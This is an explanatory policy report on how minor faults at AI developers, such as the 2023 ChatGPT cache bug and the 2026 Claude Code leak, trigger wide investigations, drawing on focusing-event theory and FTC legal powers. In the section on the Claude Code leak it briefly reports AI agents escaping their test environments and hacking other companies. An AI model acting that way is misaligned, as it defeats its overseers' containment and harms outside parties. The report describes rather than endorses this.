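# How small operational incidents lead to broad investigations of AI developers

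## Focusing events and the kinds of incident this is about

Governments sometimes open broad investigations of AI developers after technical faults that harmed hardly anyone. A regulator that learns of a bug, an outage or a brief data exposure may also ask how the company trains and advertises its models and what it does to keep young children from using them. Political scientists call an event that suddenly draws officials' attention to a neglected problem a focusing event. They developed the idea by studying oil spills and hurricanes, and it fits software bugs awkwardly.

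An early AI case began on 20 March 2023, when OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, made a server change that triggered a bug in its cache, a temporary store for frequently needed data. Some users saw the titles of strangers' conversations. According to *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, the notice OpenAI published that week, the bug may also have exposed payment-related details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers active in one nine-hour window, though never a full card number. The company believed that the number of people whose data reached someone else was "extremely low".

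Two broad inquiries followed. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, opened one on its own initiative after press reports of the bug, according to its final decision, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). It went on to question OpenAI's legal basis for training on personal data, the accuracy of ChatGPT's statements about people, the information OpenAI gave them, and the lack of an age check. It fined the company €15 million, but a judge at the Tribunale di Roma (2026) later annulled the fine on grounds of jurisdiction, without ruling on the merits.

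The American inquiry became public in July 2023. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had sent OpenAI a 20-page demand for information on its technology, products, customers and safeguards, according to Hamilton (2023), in *ChatGPT company probed over consumer protection issues*. In the law firm ArentFox Schiff's summary of the demand, *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View*, the bug is one item under data security. The rest covers topics such as advertising, scraped training data, false statements about individuals, and complaints about safety.

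The trigger of an inquiry is the incident that officials name as its starting point, or that the inquiry reportedly followed. The scope is the range of conduct the inquiry covers. The Italian authority publicly named its trigger. The link is less clear in the American case, because the FTC cited the bug in its demand but did not say publicly what had prompted it to act. Both inquiries covered most of what the company did.

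### Scarce attention and Kingdon's three streams

Officials can attend to only a small fraction of what they are responsible for. Cairney (2018), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, concludes that they have to ignore most problems, and most ways of understanding and solving them. The problems that get serious attention at a given time make up the agenda. A problem's size does little to put it on the agenda, and on Cairney's reading of the research, officials' existing beliefs and how well someone else tells the problem's story matter more.

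Most scholars start from the account that the American political scientist John Kingdon published in 1984. Kingdon described three streams of activity that run mostly independently of one another. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarises them. The problem stream consists of the conditions competing for officials' attention, which officials learn about through statistics, feedback on existing programmes, and focusing events. The policy stream consists of proposals that experts and advocates have developed, often long before anyone in power wants them. The politics stream consists of the balance of parties, pressure from interest groups, and the public mood as politicians perceive it. Occasionally the three streams come together, and for a short period somebody can join a problem to a politically acceptable solution. Kingdon called that period a policy window. The people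 who make this connection, and spend years preparing to do so, are policy entrepreneurs.

Suppose a road junction near a primary school has bad traffic counts and parents complain about it, as they do at thirty other junctions. The highways department has a costed drawing for a pedestrian crossing, which an engineer made four years ago for a different road. The council has done nothing for years. An election is due in May, and the ruling party has a majority of two. Then a van clips a child's bicycle, the child is bruised, and the local paper runs a photograph. For perhaps six weeks, the council would vote for a crossing if someone proposed one. The policy entrepreneur is the resident who has been writing to councillors all this time and brings them the drawing on Monday. She may also ask for a lower speed limit across the whole district, which she has always wanted, although it would not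 have prevented the accident because the van was reversing.

Her second request illustrates the part of Kingdon's theory that Cairney describes as established solutions chasing problems. In his account, public attention moves on in weeks but a workable proposal takes years to develop, so anyone who starts drafting after an accident is too late. In the OpenAI case, an advocacy group called the Center for AI and Digital Policy asked the FTC to investigate the company on 30 March 2023, ten days after the bug, and filed a supplement on 10 July, according to LexBlog. News of the FTC's demand broke three days later. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't establish one.

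An event also does not open a policy window by itself. Reviewing this literature in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, Signé (2026) notes that the same event can have quite different effects depending on existing public interest, how clear its causes and harms are, and whether organised groups are ready to use it.

### Birkland's potential focusing event

Kingdon, who worked from interviews with people in health and transport policy, defined focusing events too loosely for anyone to count or compare them. His definition covered crises and disasters, symbols that catch on, and even a policymaker's personal experience. One of his examples was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of medicine. Birkland (1997) gave a stricter one in *After Disaster*, a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Birkland's definition, which DeLeo and colleagues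 call the gold standard among scholars of disaster policy, has five features.

A focusing event is sudden, unlike a trend such as a slow rise in an illness, which officials can watch develop. DeLeo and colleagues argue that even the COVID-19 pandemic was not sudden enough to qualify, since it unfolded over months and experts had long expected something like it.

A focusing event is also relatively rare. Birkland gives no threshold, but something that happens every week stops drawing attention.

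A focusing event does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm. Including possible future harm matters a good deal for software, because it covers events that caused little harm but could have caused a lot.

The harm from a focusing event, actual or possible, falls on a definable place or "community of interest". Air crashes draw far more notice than car crashes, although flying is safer, because the deaths in an air crash happen in one place at one time. Birkland's later *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019) allows that the "place" of an event may be an organisation.

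Finally, policymakers and the public learn of the event at practically the same time, so those who would rather keep the matter among specialists have no chance to act before the public knows.

Birkland calls an event with these features a *potential* focusing event, because nobody can tell in advance how much attention it will get. He describes the theory as wholly retrodictive, meaning that it explains effects after the fact, and in his own work he looked for effects over the two years following an event. The word "potential" also avoids circular reasoning, because if scholars gave the name only to events that had changed the agenda, the claim that focusing events change agendas would be true by definition. An observer can instead list an event's features on the first day and find out later what effect it had.

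Two of Birkland's cases had very different results. The Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska ended fourteen years of deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 had less concrete results. By all accounts it killed no one, and the politics of nuclear power had already hardened. The industry also argued before Congress that its backup systems had worked.

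The attacks of 11 September 2001 made Birkland doubt his earlier assumption that an event narrows debate by showing people what went wrong. The hijackers' method was simple: they carried small weapons through airport checkpoints and got through unlocked cockpit doors. Yet the debate that followed covered nearly every aspect of aviation security, most of it already familiar to specialists, and the USA Patriot Act contained many provisions that the political right had wanted for years. An event may therefore draw attention to a subject while doing very little to direct that attention to the cause.

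### Small operational incidents

A small operational incident is a fault in running a company's systems or processes that causes little direct harm, usually a bug, outage, leak, or mistaken release or payment. The ChatGPT cache bug counts, even though the defect was in an open-source library maintained by others, because OpenAI chose the library and made the change that triggered the defect. A more ordinary failure that OpenAI reported on its status page also counts. Its engineers moved ChatGPT to a new cache with the connection limit set incorrectly, missed the error because test traffic never reached the limit, and restored service by switching back.

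Much of what gets AI companies into trouble is not a small operational incident. Training a model on scraped personal data is a decision rather than an operational fault. A chatbot that invents a harassment accusation against a lawyer, one of the complaints circulating when the FTC's inquiry became public, is harder to classify. It also falls outside the class because no system broke, since such models ordinarily work by producing plausible text that may be false. The Exxon Valdez spill was an operational failure, but it did enormous harm. Three Mile Island is closer to the boundary because it did little harm to the public, but a partial meltdown that wrecked the reactor core is too serious a failure to count as small.

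"Direct" harm means the harm the fault caused, not what it might have caused or what it suggested about the company. This separates the size of an incident from the alarm it causes, and the alarm is what this report tries to explain. It also means that an incident classed as small may be reclassified as more facts emerge. OpenAI first knew only that chat titles had leaked, and later found that payment details had leaked too. If it had found that full card numbers had leaked for every subscriber, the incident would no longer have counted as small.

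Several official bodies respond to incidents of this kind. The FTC is the US federal consumer protection agency. Its main tool before any lawsuit is the civil investigative demand (CID), a compulsory request for documents, written answers or testimony. The Garante enforces the European Union's data protection law in Italy. The European Commission, the Union's executive, oversees its rules for general-purpose AI models. State attorneys general are the chief legal officers of the American states and sometimes act together. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states in June 2026. The companies facing these bodies are frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

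### Why such incidents should not matter

The ChatGPT bug fits three of Birkland's five features well. It was sudden, it affected the users of a single product, and the Garante learned of it from the press like everyone else. It fits the other two poorly, because faults in large online services are common and this one did little damage. By the standard definition, it was a poor candidate for any official attention, let alone two inquiries into most of a company's business.

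A small incident might still qualify under the definition's wording about possible future harm. Showing a user a stranger's name and card expiry date does suggest something about how a company handles data. But almost every bug reveals some possible harm, and if that is enough to qualify, the definition no longer separates the events that ought to draw attention from the rest.

A better answer, at least in part, is that Birkland was measuring attention in Congress, where acting requires a majority, while a regulator can act with far less agreement. The Garante's president issued the urgent order restricting ChatGPT's use of Italians' data ten days after the bug, under a rule that lets the president act in urgent cases. When acting is that easy, less pressure may be enough to prompt it.

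The bug may have done little to prompt the investigation, since officials may already have wanted one. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, described the agency's concern in terms of reported harms, including people's sensitive information appearing in answers to others, as Michigan Public (2023) reported. In a letter on the Senate Commerce Committee (2023) website, Senator Ted Cruz quoted an article in which Khan had called for AI regulation two months before the demand leaked, and argued that the FTC was now acting on legal theories its leaders had already described to committee staff. Khan's account is of reactive oversight, which begins because of an incident and addresses its causes. Cruz's complaint that the demand served an existing programme comes close to a charge of opportunistic oversight, which uses an incident to pursue aims that officials already held or that are unrelated to it.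 An official can do both. Neither account explains why anyone in authority noticed this particular bug, when most faults in most companies' systems never prompt an official letter.

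## How a minor incident gains official attention

Birkland's definition explains fairly well why Congress notices an earthquake, but not why officials in Rome and Washington took an interest in a cache bug. Scholars of focusing events have described other ways an event can matter, though mostly in work on much larger ones. An incident may come to stand for a worry people already have, or follow others closely enough to look like part of a pattern. Organised groups may also fight over what it means, and the fight may draw more attention than the harm did.

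All of these ideas need some adapting to apply to a software fault, and statistical research on attention includes almost nothing on events this small. A leak at Anthropic in March 2026 and a congressman's letter two days later are a useful test case because the order of events is unusually clear.

### Symbols

Kingdon's example is the CAT scanner, an expensive machine that people already uneasy about medical costs could point to, even though no accident was involved. In a passage that Birkland quotes, Kingdon writes that such symbols reinforce "something already taking place" rather than start it. They catch on because they express what people already sense more vaguely.

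If that is right, the size of the incident hardly matters compared with how strong the worry is and how well the incident illustrates it. In the spring of 2023, many people were uneasy about how much personal information AI companies had collected. A chatbot that showed users the titles of strangers' conversations illustrated that worry well, while the same bug in a payroll program would not have.

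After an incident, anyone can find a worry that it seems to have symbolised, so explaining official attention this way requires evidence that the worry came first. In the FTC's case that evidence is weaker than it looks, because Lina Khan's article calling for AI regulation, which Senator Cruz quoted, came out about six weeks after the ChatGPT bug.

Birkland would prefer that scholars not call symbols focusing events, because a symbol has no definite time or place and advocates constantly try out new ones, whether or not anything has happened. He accepts that a large event can become a symbol. The Exxon Valdez spill produced pictures of oiled animals in a place Americans thought of as wilderness, and he argues that the same spill on an industrial coast would have seemed like one more insult to the environment. If a small incident gains attention by becoming a symbol, nearly all of that attention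 must come from the symbol, because the event itself is minor. This extends his argument to cases he did not study.

### Accumulation

Kingdon interviewed transport specialists over several years, and they mentioned air accidents only in 1979, after two aircraft collided over San Diego in late 1978 and a DC-10 crashed in Chicago in 1979. One crash might be a fluke, but two close together suggested that something was wrong. Birkland sees the same effect in the anthrax attacks that came within weeks of 11 September 2001. Nobody could say whether the two were connected, and each made the other more alarming.

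O'Donovan (2017), in *An Assessment of Aggregate Focusing Events, Disaster Experience, and Policy Change*, tested whether an accumulation of events matters more than the rarity of any one of them. O'Donovan studied American states that adopted policies for buying out flood-prone land, using indices of the events in the ten years before each policy change. The results support the classic view that a focusing event can trigger policy change. An exploratory result suggests that the accumulation of events over the last three of those years also matters.

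DeLeo and colleagues cite O'Donovan's study for the claim that single events tend not to open policy windows. O'Donovan's own summary is milder, concluding that either a single event or a series of events can open one. The milder version is safer to apply to other fields.

Applying the evidence about floods to software is still a guess. Every flood does real damage, so officials in a state with three floods in three years have ruined houses to consider each time. Three harmless bugs may give a developer a reputation for carelessness, or they may have no effect.

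Accumulation is also in tension with the requirement that a focusing event be rare. If both ideas are right, there is a middle range where incidents are common enough to look like a pattern but rare enough to be news. The flood study does not locate that range for software. Similarity might help incidents look like a pattern, since two leaks at one company look like a single problem, although the hijackings and the anthrax attacks were not similar.

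### Contested meaning

Birkland writes that advocates who attach a remedy to an event often argue that the remedy would have prevented the event or made it milder. Others have good reason to play the event down. After the Exxon Valdez spill, environmental groups testified to Congress more often than before and were more likely to name particular spills. Oil industry witnesses testified less often and talked about oil spills in general.

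Companies also try to settle the cause early. *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, a lecture by Birkland (2005) on his research, gives examples. After the Exxon Valdez spill, people variously blamed an act of God, a drunk captain and government interference. The hamburger chain Jack in the Box blamed its suppliers for a food poisoning outbreak, and the airline ValuJet blamed a contractor for a crash. Blame is easier to shift when an event is sudden. DeLeo and colleagues observe that those responsible can blame chance if they can present the event as unforeseeable.

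Debate about an incident's causes usually starts broad and narrows later. After the Columbine school shooting in 1999, commentators blamed guns, video games, music, parents, communities and school budgets. Congress then approved harsher penalties for school shooters and more money for school security. Birkland attributes this narrower response to the fact that Congress does not run schools, the constitution limits what it can do about entertainment, and the gun lobby was too strong.

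Small incidents leave more room than disasters do for argument about what they mean. A harmless leak is at least as open to interpretation as Three Mile Island was. The company can say that nobody was harmed, its critics can say that the next leak will be worse, and there are no casualties to settle the question. If Columbine is a guide, the argument eventually narrows to fit the powers of the institution that takes it up, though an institution with wide powers may not need to narrow it much.

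### What the statistical studies measured

In *After Disaster*, Birkland tried to explain why some disasters draw more attention than others of the same kind. He compared how much the agenda grew around each event with the deaths and damage it caused and the number of people it could reasonably have affected. In the 2005 lecture he describes a fuller "political model", in which attention also depends on media coverage, how many people mobilise to speak about the issue, and the tone of the debate about existing policy.

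Birkland's model of focusing events fits earthquakes better than hurricanes. He attributes this to organisation. Seismologists and engineers had pressed for a national earthquake programme for years and got one in 1977, while the much smaller community of hurricane specialists got a comparable programme for wind only in 2004. The difference shows in congressional testimony, where witnesses who referred to a particular earthquake talked mostly about disaster relief and the other earthquake witnesses talked mostly about the national programme. Hurricane witnesses talked mostly about relief either way. Birkland's 1998 article *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* also argues that events can change which issues dominate a field and lead interest groups to mobilise, to an extent that depends on how the field is organised.

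Birkland's model may help explain how small incidents gain official attention. If mobilisation and media coverage raise attention separately from deaths and damage, an incident that killed nobody could still draw attention through them. But Birkland estimated the model on disasters, so applying it to a bug extrapolates well beyond his data.

DeLeo and colleagues studied attention to five infectious diseases over 103 quarters, from 1995 to the third quarter of 2020. For each quarter, they counted mentions of the diseases in the Congressional Record, which publishes what members say on the floor of Congress, and in the headlines and opening paragraphs of *New York Times* stories. They then used negative binomial regression, a method suited to highly variable counts, to relate those mentions to the number of human cases worldwide.

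In a pooled analysis of every outbreak except COVID-19, an increase of one standard deviation, about 39,500 cases, was associated with about 26% more entries in the Congressional Record and 48% more stories in the newspaper. When each outbreak was analyzed separately, COVID-19 had by far the largest effect. An increase of one standard deviation, about 1.7 million cases, was associated with almost 70% more entries and over 300% more stories.

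Those percentages look like the model's coefficients read directly as percentages. Coefficients in a model of this kind are normally logarithms, so the first figure would mean that entries roughly doubled, and the second that stories rose about thirtyfold. That rise is too large to take literally, especially with only nine months of COVID-19 data. The ranking of the outbreaks is more believable than the sizes of the effects.

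The H5N1 strain of bird flu never infected more than 120 people in a year, but an increase of one standard deviation, about eight cases, was associated with about a third more entries in the Congressional Record. Swine flu made hundreds of thousands of people ill in 2009, and its effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Members of Congress seem to have responded to what bird flu might become if it started to spread easily between people. Bird flu therefore fits the part of Birkland's definition about possible future harm, though it had done very little actual harm.

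This evidence has limits. Bird flu had no clear effect on the newspaper's coverage, so front-page stories may not explain Congress's interest. The outbreak also lasted for years, which gave officials time to plan, whereas a leak can be over within hours.

Neither project includes software faults, so neither can show how one gets noticed. Birkland admits that scholars tend to study fields prone to disaster, which may amount to choosing cases by their outcome. Both projects also measure attention in Congress as a whole, so their counts might miss a letter from one member or a regulator's confidential demand. Birkland's early work measured the size of the agenda and not the content of the debate, so it cannot show whether an inquiry went beyond the event that started it.

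*Upsetting the agenda* (Alexandrova, 2015) comes closer to the right design because it includes events that officials ignored. It examines which foreign crises reached the agenda of the European Council, the summit of the European Union's national leaders, from 1975 to 2012. Crises were more likely to reach the agenda if they were man-made rather than natural, caused more deaths, or happened in neighbouring countries, and less likely if they competed with other crises. The leaders issued a declaration on an earthquake in Iran in 1990 but none on the Haitian earthquake of January 2010, which killed and affected over five times as many people. Their next summit after the Haitian earthquake was about Greek debt.

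Deaths helped get an event onto the Council's agenda, but Alexandrova found that the amount of attention it then received depended on the Union's strategic interests, such as trade with the country concerned. Something similar may be true of small incidents. A study of them would have to start with a complete list of faults, perhaps those on companies' status pages, and count how many led to an official letter. The evidence from the European Council suggests that it should also record what else was in the news the week of each fault.

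### Availability cascades

Birkland's model includes media coverage but doesn't explain how coverage could grow from an incident that caused almost no harm. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, offers an explanation. It builds on the availability heuristic, a psychological finding that people judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In an availability cascade, people hear a belief more often, find it more plausible and repeat it, which exposes others to it and continues the cycle.

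Suppose a water company flushes a main, and the taps in one street run brown for an afternoon because of harmless iron. A resident posts a photograph. Her neighbour, who had a stomach ache that week, replies that this might explain it. A third person has seen no brown water and feels fine, but he assumes two neighbours wouldn't complain for no reason, so he shares the photograph with a warning. A chemistry teacher in the same street is fairly sure it's iron, but she says nothing because the conversation has turned to children and she doesn't want to seem indifferent. By Friday, a search for the town's water brings up forty alarmed messages, all of which go back to one photograph and one stomach ache. The local councillor has received eleven emails and calls for an inquiry into the water company, although he privately suspects iron too.

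The man who passed on the photograph is part of what Kuran and Sunstein call an informational cascade, because he relies on other people's apparent beliefs in place of his own evidence. The teacher is part of a reputational cascade, because she has evidence but keeps it to herself out of concern for what people would think of her. The councillor is responding to both, since he learns from the emails what voters believe and how disagreeing would hurt him. Some activists understand this process and deliberately encourage it, and Kuran and Sunstein call them availability entrepreneurs. They resemble Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs, except that they spread a belief about a danger, with or without a solution.

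A cascade grows by repetition, so the first event can be tiny. The theory therefore complements Birkland's. It also suggests that, in the accumulation route, some of what looks like a series of incidents is one incident that people keep retelling.

Kuran and Sunstein worried mainly that cascades produce bad regulation. One of their cases was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls built beside buried chemical waste, where they thought the public was more alarmed than the health evidence justified. They accepted that a cascade can also draw attention to a real and neglected danger. The main difficulty in using the idea is that the two kinds of cascade look much alike while they are happening. Telling them apart takes independent evidence about the danger, which outsiders seldom have about a company's internal systems.

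### The Claude Code leak

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic released a routine update to Claude Code, its AI tool for writing software, and included a debugging file meant for internal use. The file pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage that held the tool's full source code, nearly 2,000 files and 500,000 lines. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, Chaofan Shou quickly found the leak, and within hours developers had copied the code across GitHub, a site for sharing software. They could read about dozens of finished features that Anthropic had not yet released.

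Anthropic said that the release had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, reported that it also did not expose the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The release did expose the "harness", the software that surrounds the model and tells it how to use other tools. This was a small operational incident, and a slightly odd one because it was most likely to harm Anthropic, whose competitors could now study its product.

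The leak was also the latest of several. Nolan recalls that an early version of Claude Code had exposed its code in February 2025. Days before the new leak, Anthropic had accidentally left close to 3,000 files open to the public, including a draft announcement of a powerful unreleased model called Mythos. The draft described the model's cybersecurity risks as unprecedented.

People disagreed at once about what the leak meant. Anthropic called it "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, told Nolan that large companies usually have several checks before code goes out, and that Anthropic seemed to lack them. Anthropic denied that anyone had bypassed its normal safeguards. Axios found it ironic that a company marketing itself as the safety-first AI lab had published its own source code. Of all the coverage,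 this comes closest to Kingdon's scanner, because it uses a packaging mistake to illustrate a doubt about whether Anthropic is as careful as it claims.

On Thursday 2 April, Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey who works on AI and cybersecurity, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* describes the letter. Gottheimer began by supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon and criticising the Trump administration for blocking Claude from government contracts. He then raised four matters, which relate to the packaging error in quite different ways.

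One was the leak itself. Gottheimer wrote that Claude was critical to national security operations and that the country would lose its competitive edge "if it is replicated". This presented a company's loss of trade secrets as a public harm, as Birkland's account of framing would predict. The argument is only partly convincing, because anyone with the leaked code could copy the harness, but copying Claude would require the weights or some other route to the model's abilities. However, Paz thought the code might help sophisticated attackers understand Anthropic's systems and get around its safeguards.

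Gottheimer also asked why Anthropic had rolled back some of its internal safety protocols. The company had done this some weeks earlier, according to *Congressman Presses Anthropic on Claude Code Source Leak and Safety Rollbacks*. The rollback was a deliberate policy change and would have been just as open to question if the software update had gone out correctly.

His point about Chinese hacking concerned misuse by outsiders. He referred to a group backed by the Chinese Communist Party that had hacked Claude the year before, and said he feared Mythos would lead to more cyberattacks. The packaging error had little to do with this, but the earlier mistake did, because the files it exposed had made the risks of Mythos public a few days before he wrote.

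The remaining matter was distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It doesn't require the stronger model's source code. Gottheimer wanted Anthropic to do everything it could to stop Chinese companies such as DeepSeek from distilling Claude. Anthropic had itself raised the problem in February, when it reported industrial-scale campaigns by three Chinese laboratories, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns*.

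The leak prompted Gottheimer's letter, which covered most of his concerns about Anthropic. One of its four subjects came from the leak, and the other three predated it. The dates alone are not enough to judge whether the letter was opportunistic.

Of the explanations above, accumulation and existing worries fit best. Axios reports that Gottheimer asked about source code "leaks", in the plural, and mentions the earlier Claude Code leak in describing why he wrote. The February 2025 leak is a useful comparison because it involved the same product and the same sort of mistake. Nolan's account of it ends with Anthropic withdrawing the software and mentions no official reaction. By 2026 there had been a second leak, but also a fight with the Pentagon, a Chinese hacking case and an unreleased model with alarming capabilities. The lack of any mention of an official letter in a news story is weak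 evidence that nobody sent one, and the comparison can't separate the effect of a repeated leak from the effects of these other events.

The evidence for a cascade is weaker. The story spread fast, but Gottheimer wrote his letter within two days and already held most of the concerns in it. An official who follows a subject closely can react to the news without waiting for the public to become alarmed.

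The letter included questions for Anthropic about Claude's capabilities, the risk of malicious use and its exposure to further attacks. As the company's reply, Axios printed a statement Anthropic had made on Tuesday, before the letter was written. In it, Anthropic discussed the leak and promised measures to prevent another, but did not mention safety policy, hacking or distillation.

Gottheimer got a clearer result from a later letter. Anthropic had given about forty companies access to Mythos so that they could find weaknesses in their systems, under an agreement that stopped them from sharing what they found. He asked Anthropic to lift that restriction. *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026), published by his office on 18 May, announced that the company had made exceptions for urgent threats. Neither the announcement nor the letter mentions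 the source code. The single request, which had a simple remedy, seems to have achieved more than the earlier letter's wide set of questions after a mishap, though two letters are not much to generalise from.

Distillation also continued to draw official attention. The White House issued a memorandum about it on 23 April, which a letter from Rep. Latta's office cites, and members of Congress have been investigating Chinese distillation campaigns. Anthropic's February report is enough to explain that interest without the leak.

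Gottheimer wrote alone about the packaging error, but more serious incidents drew more signatures. Reuters' *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that 29 House members signed the letter to OpenAI after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and hacked other companies. A single member of Congress cannot compel an answer, so Anthropic was free to ignore Gottheimer's questions, though a regulator acting on the same news could have demanded the documents.

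## The legal powers that turn a narrow incident into a wide inquiry

A regulator that writes to a company after an incident usually has to show that its questions concern a subject it has power over, but seldom that they concern the incident itself. An agency that hears about a cache bug can therefore end up asking about advertising. How far it can go depends on which legal instrument it uses, how broadly it may define the subject of its inquiry, and what the company can do to resist.

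### From a letter to a lawsuit

A legislator can ask about anything in a letter, like Gottheimer's to Anthropic, but can't compel an answer, because in Congress only committees can issue subpoenas. In September 2023, Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on a committee that Democrats controlled, sent the FTC's chair eight questions about AI. He gave her two weeks to reply but could not enforce the deadline.

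Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, the FTC can require a company to file special reports about its organisation, conduct and management. In a memo on its powers, the FTC (2025) explains that it can order these reports for studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose. If a company still refuses thirty days after a notice of default, it owes a penalty for each further day.

In January 2024 the FTC sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about partnerships between AI companies and cloud providers. It also asked what they had told other government authorities, including foreign ones, in related inquiries, so an answer to one could reach another. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how their chatbots affect children and teenagers, and how they make money from users' attention. Neither study followed a software fault. By the time of the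 second, parents were suing several chatbot makers over their children's suicides, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC*.

For a suspected breach of consumer law, the FTC uses a civil investigative demand (CID). The recipient must answer its written questions under oath, according to section 57b-1 of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* (2011). In October 2026 the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The FTC needs only a reason to believe that the recipient may have relevant information, so it can send a CID to a company it doesn't suspect of anything. Each demand must state the conduct under investigation and the law that applies to it. If a company refuses to comply, the FTC can ask a federal district court to enforce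 the demand, and the company is in contempt only if it disobeys the court.

The FTC normally keeps these investigations private. ArentFox Schiff called the leak of the 2023 demand to OpenAI extraordinary for that reason, and noted that many FTC investigations end without enforcement action. Outsiders can therefore rarely compare a demand's scope with whatever prompted it.

State attorneys general can send similar demands under their own states' consumer laws, alone or together, as 42 states did with OpenAI. A company that satisfies the FTC may still have to answer the states' demands.

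A lawsuit can have the most serious consequences for a company, but it allows narrower questions than an investigation. The FTC can sue only if it has reason to believe that the company is breaking or has broken the law, and once it has sued, each side can demand only evidence that bears on the claims. The FTC can therefore ask its broadest questions before it formally accuses the company.

### Morton Salt

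American courts allow that early questioning largely because of a dispute between the FTC and salt producers. In the 1940s the FTC ordered twenty producers and their trade association to stop certain pricing practices. A federal appeals court upheld the order with changes, and the companies filed reports showing that they had complied. Just over four years later, the FTC told them to file much more detailed reports, including their prices and terms of sale since the beginning of 1944, although it had no evidence of a new violation. Morton Salt and International Salt refused, arguing that the agency was on a fishing expedition.

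In *United States v. Morton Salt Co* (1950), the Supreme Court ruled that a federal agency could demand information from companies even if it was only fishing for evidence of a violation. Courts can summon evidence only when it is relevant to a case before them, but Justice Robert Jackson saw no reason to restrict an agency with a duty to enforce the law in the same way. He compared such an agency to a grand jury, which can investigate because it suspects that the law is being violated, or "even just because it wants assurance that it is not." An agency's demand is lawful if the inquiry is within its authority, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant.

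Under that test, judges measure relevance against the subject of the investigation, which the agency chooses, and not against the event that prompted it. If the FTC had been investigating only the ChatGPT bug, a question about how OpenAI advertises its models would have been hard to justify. If it was investigating whether OpenAI misleads or harms consumers, advertising was an obvious topic and the bug was one piece of evidence.

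Jackson accepted that an investigation could exceed the agency's power if it was too sweeping and too unrelated to its proper subject. One of the salt companies had warned that the FTC might next make car manufacturers file actual cars with their reports. Jackson replied that the law would stop the agency "considerably short" of that, but this limit still allows broad investigations.

The salt case was about section 6 reports. Congress created the FTC's consumer protection CIDs thirty years later, and courts apply much the same test to them. But the FTC has to state the suspected conduct in each CID, so the recipient can check the questions against that description. This gives little protection if the agency words the description broadly.

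### How far "unfair or deceptive" stretches

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. In the memo on its powers, the FTC says a practice is deceptive if it involves a material statement or omission that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC generally has authority over AI developers, though not over banks or common carriers.

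Suppose a running app shows some users other people's routes for an hour before an engineer fixes it, and nobody is harmed. The company's website promises that routes are private, so the FTC can ask whether that promise was deceptive. It can then ask about the company's other privacy promises, including one in a 2019 advertisement. To judge whether users were likely to suffer a substantial injury, it needs to know what else the app records and who receives the data. The app also records heart rates, and one recipient is an insurance broker, so the FTC asks for the contract. Each question follows reasonably from the one before, but together they cover most of the business, and the original fault becomes a small part of the inquiry.

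The FTC also makes these demands easier to send by approving them in advance. A commissioner can sign a CID only under a resolution of the full Commission, but the resolution can cover a whole field. The agency announced one for AI on 21 November 2023, according to National Law Review's *AI Enforcement Update* (2023). It lasts ten years and covers products that use AI, claim to be made with it, or claim to detect it. Proskauer's *New FTC Resolution Confirms Commission's Intent to Regulate AI* (2023) describes the resolution as pre-authorising compulsory process across a broad topic.

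Small incidents matter more under this arrangement because staff can start a new investigation after a fault at an AI developer without a majority vote. They need a commissioner's signature and a plausible connection to consumer harm, which even a minor bug may provide.

### The dispute over the FTC's authority over AI

In the September 2023 letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, Cruz argued that Congress had never given the FTC a mandate to regulate AI. He wrote that the agency had traditionally acted on harm from a product's use but was now targeting a product's design, which he compared to regulating how cell phones are built in order to enforce the do-not-call registry. He also objected to questions about the contents of OpenAI's training data and about "disinformation" in ChatGPT's answers, because he thought they led towards policing lawful speech.

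Cruz asked whether, before sending the demand, the FTC had evidence giving it reason to believe that OpenAI had violated section 5. Congress requires the FTC to have reason to believe there is a violation before it sues, but not before it sends a CID. Cruz also wrote that an investigation requires more than "fanciful speculation", which is hard to reconcile with *Morton Salt*.

His point about speech is stronger, because an agency can't justify an inquiry outside its authority by showing that the material it wants is relevant. Congress has not made it illegal for a chatbot to be biased or wrong. But a company that advertises its chatbot as accurate is making a claim to consumers, and the FTC can investigate whether it is true. That lets the FTC examine much of what models produce, even if it has no authority over the opinions in that output.

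That April, five months before Cruz wrote, FTC chair Lina Khan said, "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books," as quoted in Fox Business' *ChatGPT creator OpenAI under investigation by FTC*. On this view, the FTC needs no mandate for AI because it is applying an old law to new products. Cruz also asked whether the OpenAI demand came under an omnibus resolution. Ten weeks later, the Commission adopted its omnibus resolution for AI by a 3–0 vote, with all three votes from Democrats.

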